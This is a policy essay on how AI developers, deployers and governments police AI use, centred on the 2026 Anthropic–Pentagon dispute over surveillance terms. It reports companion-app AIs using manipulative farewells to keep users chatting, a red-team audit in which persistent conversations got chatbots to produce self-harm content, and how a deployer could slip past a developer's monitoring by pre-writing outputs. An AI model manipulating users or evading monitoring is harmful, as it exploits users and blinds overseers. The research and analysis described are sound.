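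Some rules are hard to audit however much is spent, because an automated judge can't reliably apply a rule if people don't agree on what breaks it. The researchers had also prepared indirect requests, which hid the forbidden task in a story or role-play. Three of the researchers separately judged a sample of the answers, and their agreement was close to chance, so the team left these requests out of the main test.

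Actions, OpenAI's name for the links between custom GPTs and outside services, are another weak point. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and several collected passwords or other sensitive information, which OpenAI prohibits. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. A person who tells a custom GPT about her health may be sending that information to a company she has never heard of.

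**Companion apps.** Products outside any developer's store are harder to connect with a policy. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

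| App | Manipulative farewells |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish, a wellness app, and about 31% including it. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions said they needed the user or described grabbing the user's arm.

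De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages after saying goodbye, compared with 3.6 when the companion said it had "one more thing" to say. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

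That seems close to the manipulative techniques Anthropic forbids, which distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. But De Freitas and colleagues didn't test the apps against any developer's policy, and an app that runs on its own model has no outside policy to break. They found no such tactics in Flourish, which suggests that a companion app can let users leave without trying to stop them.

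The experiment also illustrates how a deployer can get round a model developer's monitoring, although the researchers weren't trying to do this. Their companion ran on GPT-4, but they had written its farewells in advance. If a commercial app did the same, the model would not generate the manipulative sentence. The model developer might see it only if the user replied and the app sent the earlier messages back to the model.

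Responsibility can also extend to users who create characters. Character.ai advertises millions of user-made characters, and the researchers tested a random selection of popular ones. A clingy farewell from one of these characters may be partly due to the description another user wrote for it.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, compared what developers sell to deployers with what they give the public. The researchers tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI to produce harmful content, such as encouragement of self-harm, through persistent conversations in English and French. They succeeded in 35% of 420 attempts.

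Through the API, 2% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Haiku model, compared with 62% against each of the OpenAI and Google models. In the consumer apps, 38% succeeded against ChatGPT, 67% against Gemini and 5% against Meta AI, which blocks many requests before the model can answer. The ChatGPT app used different models from the one the researchers tested through the API, most often a smaller one, so the app's extra safeguards may not explain its lower rate.

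The audit is relevant to deployers, even though none of the harms was surveillance. A company that builds on an API gets the model's own training and perhaps some filters. It doesn't automatically get everything the developer adds to its own app, so the company's product can be less safe than the developer's app even if the company does nothing wrong.

### Who should do the policing

Rodriguez and colleagues want developers to make their models comply with the developers' own policies before other companies build products on those models. The gap between 2% and 62% in the Canadian audit supports this, because every product inherits the weaknesses of its model. But even with better training, Claude can't tell whether the man in the recruiter's request really applied for a job.

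The software firm could easily check that by restricting the assistant to people in its customers' applicant lists, which would stop the recruiter without anyone reading her messages. The deployer is usually best placed to stop misuse by end users, since it knows what normal use of its product looks like and can ban one person without harming the rest. This fails when the deployer profits from the violation. For example, a companion app that earns money from advertising has little reason to help its users leave.

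Developers have mixed motives too, because deployers are their paying customers. Companies might be frank about this in securities filings, since investors can sue over misleading statements. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", along with risks related to the Pentagon and the chief executive's reputation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways, none about policing customers, and describes such filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate. Even a blunt admission about customers would be weak evidence, because lawyers write risk factors to cover what might go wrong and rarely indicate how often it does.

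Steel and colleagues argue that regulators are needed. A chatbot that refuses too much loses users to its competitors, so companies correct that mistake themselves. Companies rarely lose a customer when a chatbot harms someone, so they have no similar incentive to make it safer. The argument is even stronger for surveillance, because the target was never a customer.

They want regulators to judge the finished product, including the choice of model, and they support Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and set safety duties specifically for consumer chatbots. Those duties might cover the companion apps but probably not a hiring assistant sold to businesses. The regulator would enforce the law, so rules that exist only in a developer's policy would still depend on the developer for enforcement.

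**Identity checks.** A developer could also verify its customers' identities before selling to them. Anthropic's commercial terms already require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use Claude. Such checks make it harder for a banned company to return under a new name, and they give investigators somewhere to start. They do little about the recruiter, who works for a real company that would pass them.

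To reach end users, deployers would have to verify them as well, which seems out of proportion for most products. A person who talks to a companion app about her marriage has good reason not to want her passport linked to the conversation, and every deployer that stores such documents gives thieves another place to steal them from. Checking only deployers avoids most of these problems, since a company that sells software has much less claim to anonymity than a private person.

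The main objection to auditing every product is cost. The GPT audit was nearly free because anyone could open the products. A developer can't remotely test a hiring assistant that runs inside a customer's network, so it would have to send staff or rely on documents. A large deployer can absorb the cost, but a two-person company may give up or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

I think the most serious objection to making developers enforce these restrictions is their market power. Routers let customers compare developers and switch between them, so OpenAI now decides whether to approve businesses that make it easier to leave OpenAI. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to build competing products, and requiring customers to explain how they use it could reveal their plans. A developer could refuse a troublesome competitor and call it a safety decision, and outsiders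 would struggle to prove otherwise. Publishing the approval criteria and allowing appeals to someone outside the company would reduce that risk. Someone responsible could still see where each request comes from, which is the main advantage of approval.

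## Government customers and the dispute over surveillance terms

If an AI supplier refuses a government's terms, the government can buy from a competitor, as any customer could, but it can also punish the supplier. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system finds and attacks targets by itself. Two lawsuits followed and made public many contract details and emails that would normally have stayed secret.

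### The terms before the dispute

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy prohibits much of what an army or an intelligence agency does, including designing weapons, managing a battlefield and tracking people without their consent. Anthropic therefore reserves the right to sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's public mission and legal powers. It may do so if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The clause doesn't restrict such contracts to democracies or require Anthropic to publish them.

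*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the Pentagon's tailored policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

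The Pentagon didn't treat those two bans as a security risk at the time. One of its agencies cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

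Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the ban on autonomous warfare mainly by arguing that Claude couldn't yet do this work reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He made a similar argument about surveillance, saying that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also argued that AI had made it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers didn't have in mind when they wrote the current rules. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

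Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

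Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation. He also barred companies that do business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence.

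Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, gave the formal justification later, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two days later, when the designation had already been signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

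### Two designations and two courts

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the Pentagon designated the company under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41, from a supply chain security act of 2018 |
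| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

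In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Her evidence included Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for considering it a greater risk. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a supply chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the record didn't show what milder measures the government had considered.

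The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, rather than for the company's views on regulating AI. The majority also accepted that Claude posed a genuine risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

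Lin discussed what appear to be some of the same events and found them much less alarming. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor about Claude's use in the operation. The record doesn't show what the concern was, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

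The majority has a point about reliability, since a commander can't have a model refuse an order halfway through an operation. But its reasoning could apply to every leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading fits the statute better, because the statute's definition begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which a supplier would hide, and Anthropic had put its restrictions in the contract.

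The cases concern what a government may do, beyond declining to buy, to a company that refuses its terms. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's restrictions were wise or required the Pentagon to accept them. Lin stressed that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer similarly told the Washington judges that the government can choose not to buy Claude if the model doesn't meet its needs.

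On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists the case as ongoing in November.

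For now, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. Lin's ruling, which was still in effect in late September, lifts the wider bans covering other federal agencies and contractors' unrelated business. In her court, the government had already retreated from Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said military contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

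The dispute was still expensive for Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the government's measures, and it feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in place. Other developers may conclude that refusing a government's terms can cost them far more than the government contract is worth. Anthropic makes this argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

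### OpenAI's agreement and principles

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It already had a one-year contract from June 2025, also worth up to $200 million. OpenAI published the new wording, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the standard that Anthropic had refused.

The contract's limits mostly refer to existing rules. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so unless the contract fixes the current version, the department could loosen this limit without asking OpenAI. In intelligence work, the handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and with other existing law. This requirement adds little protection where the law has gaps.

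OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its approach protects better than a usage policy alone because it runs the models in the cloud, keeps full control over their safety systems and involves staff with security clearances. The argument is reasonable, since a technical safeguard can stop a use that a contract only prohibits. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge at the time.

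Within days, OpenAI was revising the agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported on 3 March that the new wording was meant to prevent the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance, although the two sides had reportedly not yet signed it. The revision suggests that a promise to obey the law was not enough even for OpenAI, and that the Pentagon was willing to discuss an explicit limit on surveillance with one company while punishing another for insisting on one.

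OpenAI described its general position in OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, and it has a longer document called Principles for National Security Partnerships. In the principles, OpenAI declines to support three kinds of use:

- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgement and accountability
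- uses that evade legal duties or oversight

The principles require people to make informed decisions about the conditions of a weapon's use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but not to approve each of its actions. OpenAI also says that human judgement must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to the system or lack time to check it. This guidance is more specific than the human-review rule in OpenAI's general usage policies.

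OpenAI prefers democratic partners but says strategic alignment may count in favour of allies that don't fit a democratic framework. It compares its process for judging proposed uses to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent for later ones. Courts publish their precedents, but OpenAI promises only to share its own internally and to announce any resulting changes to its principles.

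OpenAI's usage policies also require the company's approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, so it can refuse a project before it starts. The approval process gives OpenAI no information about what the agency does later, and the company has a commercial interest in approving projects.

### What "mass domestic surveillance" leaves out

Both companies oppose domestic mass surveillance, but their wording covers different people. Anthropic's ban refers to "Americans", while OpenAI's definition covers a government's surveillance of its own population and anyone else within its jurisdiction. The table applies each standard, as worded, to four hypothetical cases.

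| What an agency does | "All lawful uses" | Anthropic's ban | OpenAI's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys location records for millions of American phones and maps who met whom | Allowed if lawful | Probably forbidden | Allowed if authorised and limited |
| Compiles a file on one American suspect | Allowed if lawful | Not covered | Allowed if authorised and limited |
| Monitors all foreign students in the United States | Allowed if lawful | Probably not covered | Allowed if authorised and limited |
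| Monitors every phone in a foreign country | Allowed if lawful | Not covered | Not covered as domestic surveillance |

OpenAI's entries are conditional because it opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". A nationwide programme might therefore be acceptable if a statute authorises it and sets some limits. But the definition also includes retaliating against people for exercising their rights and inferring sensitive traits in order to disadvantage them, even though an agency could do either to a single person.

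Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance applies whether or not a law authorises the programme, but the word "mass" doesn't specify how many people must be surveilled before the ban applies. An agent could compile detailed files on Americans one at a time and finish 50,000 in a month. Each file might be a legitimate investigation, yet the agent could go from targeted to mass surveillance this way without any extra staff.

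The last row shows how much the companies leave to governments. Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's phone surveillance system. But if an American intelligence agency monitored the same 25 million SIM cards from abroad, neither company's ban on domestic surveillance would apply. The tailored policy expressly allowed some foreign intelligence work. The companies are following American law, which has long given agencies more freedom to spy on foreigners abroad than on Americans, but that distinction would not protect the people of Mali.

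### Who should set the limits

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The serious argument behind the insult is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If every supplier could decide which lawful operations its products may support, the military would depend on the opinions of many private companies. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a critical product. OpenAI partly agrees, and its principles call for accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", to decide how governments use AI.

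Developers can answer that the law was written for a time when surveillance took far more work. Data brokers, for example, sell records of where people's phones have been. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required police to get a warrant for a person's location history from a phone company. The Court didn't decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker, and American agencies have bought such data without warrants. These records used to be of limited use because people had to study them. An AI system could combine them with public posts and report on the private life of everyone in a city, though each purchase might be lawful.

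This is a good reason to change the law, and a somewhat weaker reason to let a developer fill the gap with contract terms. A contract binds only the two parties, who can agree to change it in private. The people under surveillance usually can't enforce it and may never hear of it. The Pentagon can also buy from someone else, as it did. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of such work but didn't protect Americans from another company's model.

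Congress may take years to act, and until then a company's refusal at least forces a public argument. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced another remedy, an initiative to give oversight bodies expertise and tools for supervising governments' use of AI. This would address accountability better than a company's veto could, provided those bodies have the power to stop an agency.

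Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability, because it has tested Claude extensively and may know better than a general when Claude makes mistakes. It has no such expertise on whether a reliable system should watch Americans, and there its claim rests on the freedom of any business to decline a job. How much power that freedom gives Anthropic depends on the competition. Anthropic had no veto if there were many equivalent vendors, as Hegseth described the market. A refusal by the only company able to do the work would come close to a veto, and the government's argument would then be much stronger.

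### What Anthropic could check

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both bans, Anthropic would have had almost no way to enforce them. According to Lin's order, the tailored policy was only a contractual limit. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Anthropic was therefore relying on the Pentagon to report its own violations. The same facts undermine Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation.

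Training is the only safeguard that stays with the model, so the model could still refuse some requests. But a model given a batch of location records may be unable to determine whether they belong to Americans, or whether the batch is one of a thousand like it.

OpenAI's cloud arrangement should let it see more of how its models are used, because they run on systems where it controls the safeguards. But OpenAI accepts in its principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, which is where a secret surveillance programme would operate.

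An air strike in Iran showed how little a developer may know about how its model is used. The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the Pentagon was still allowed to use Claude. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

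The cause is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

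In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). If Anthropic can't find this out after an attack that made news around the world, it is unlikely to notice a secret search through Americans' location records.

More information might not have revealed a breach either. Anthropic's two terms banned domestic surveillance, which the strike did not involve, and weapons that act without a human decision. If Claude did help to select the school and an officer approved the target after glancing at it for a few seconds, the Pentagon would apparently have kept to both terms.
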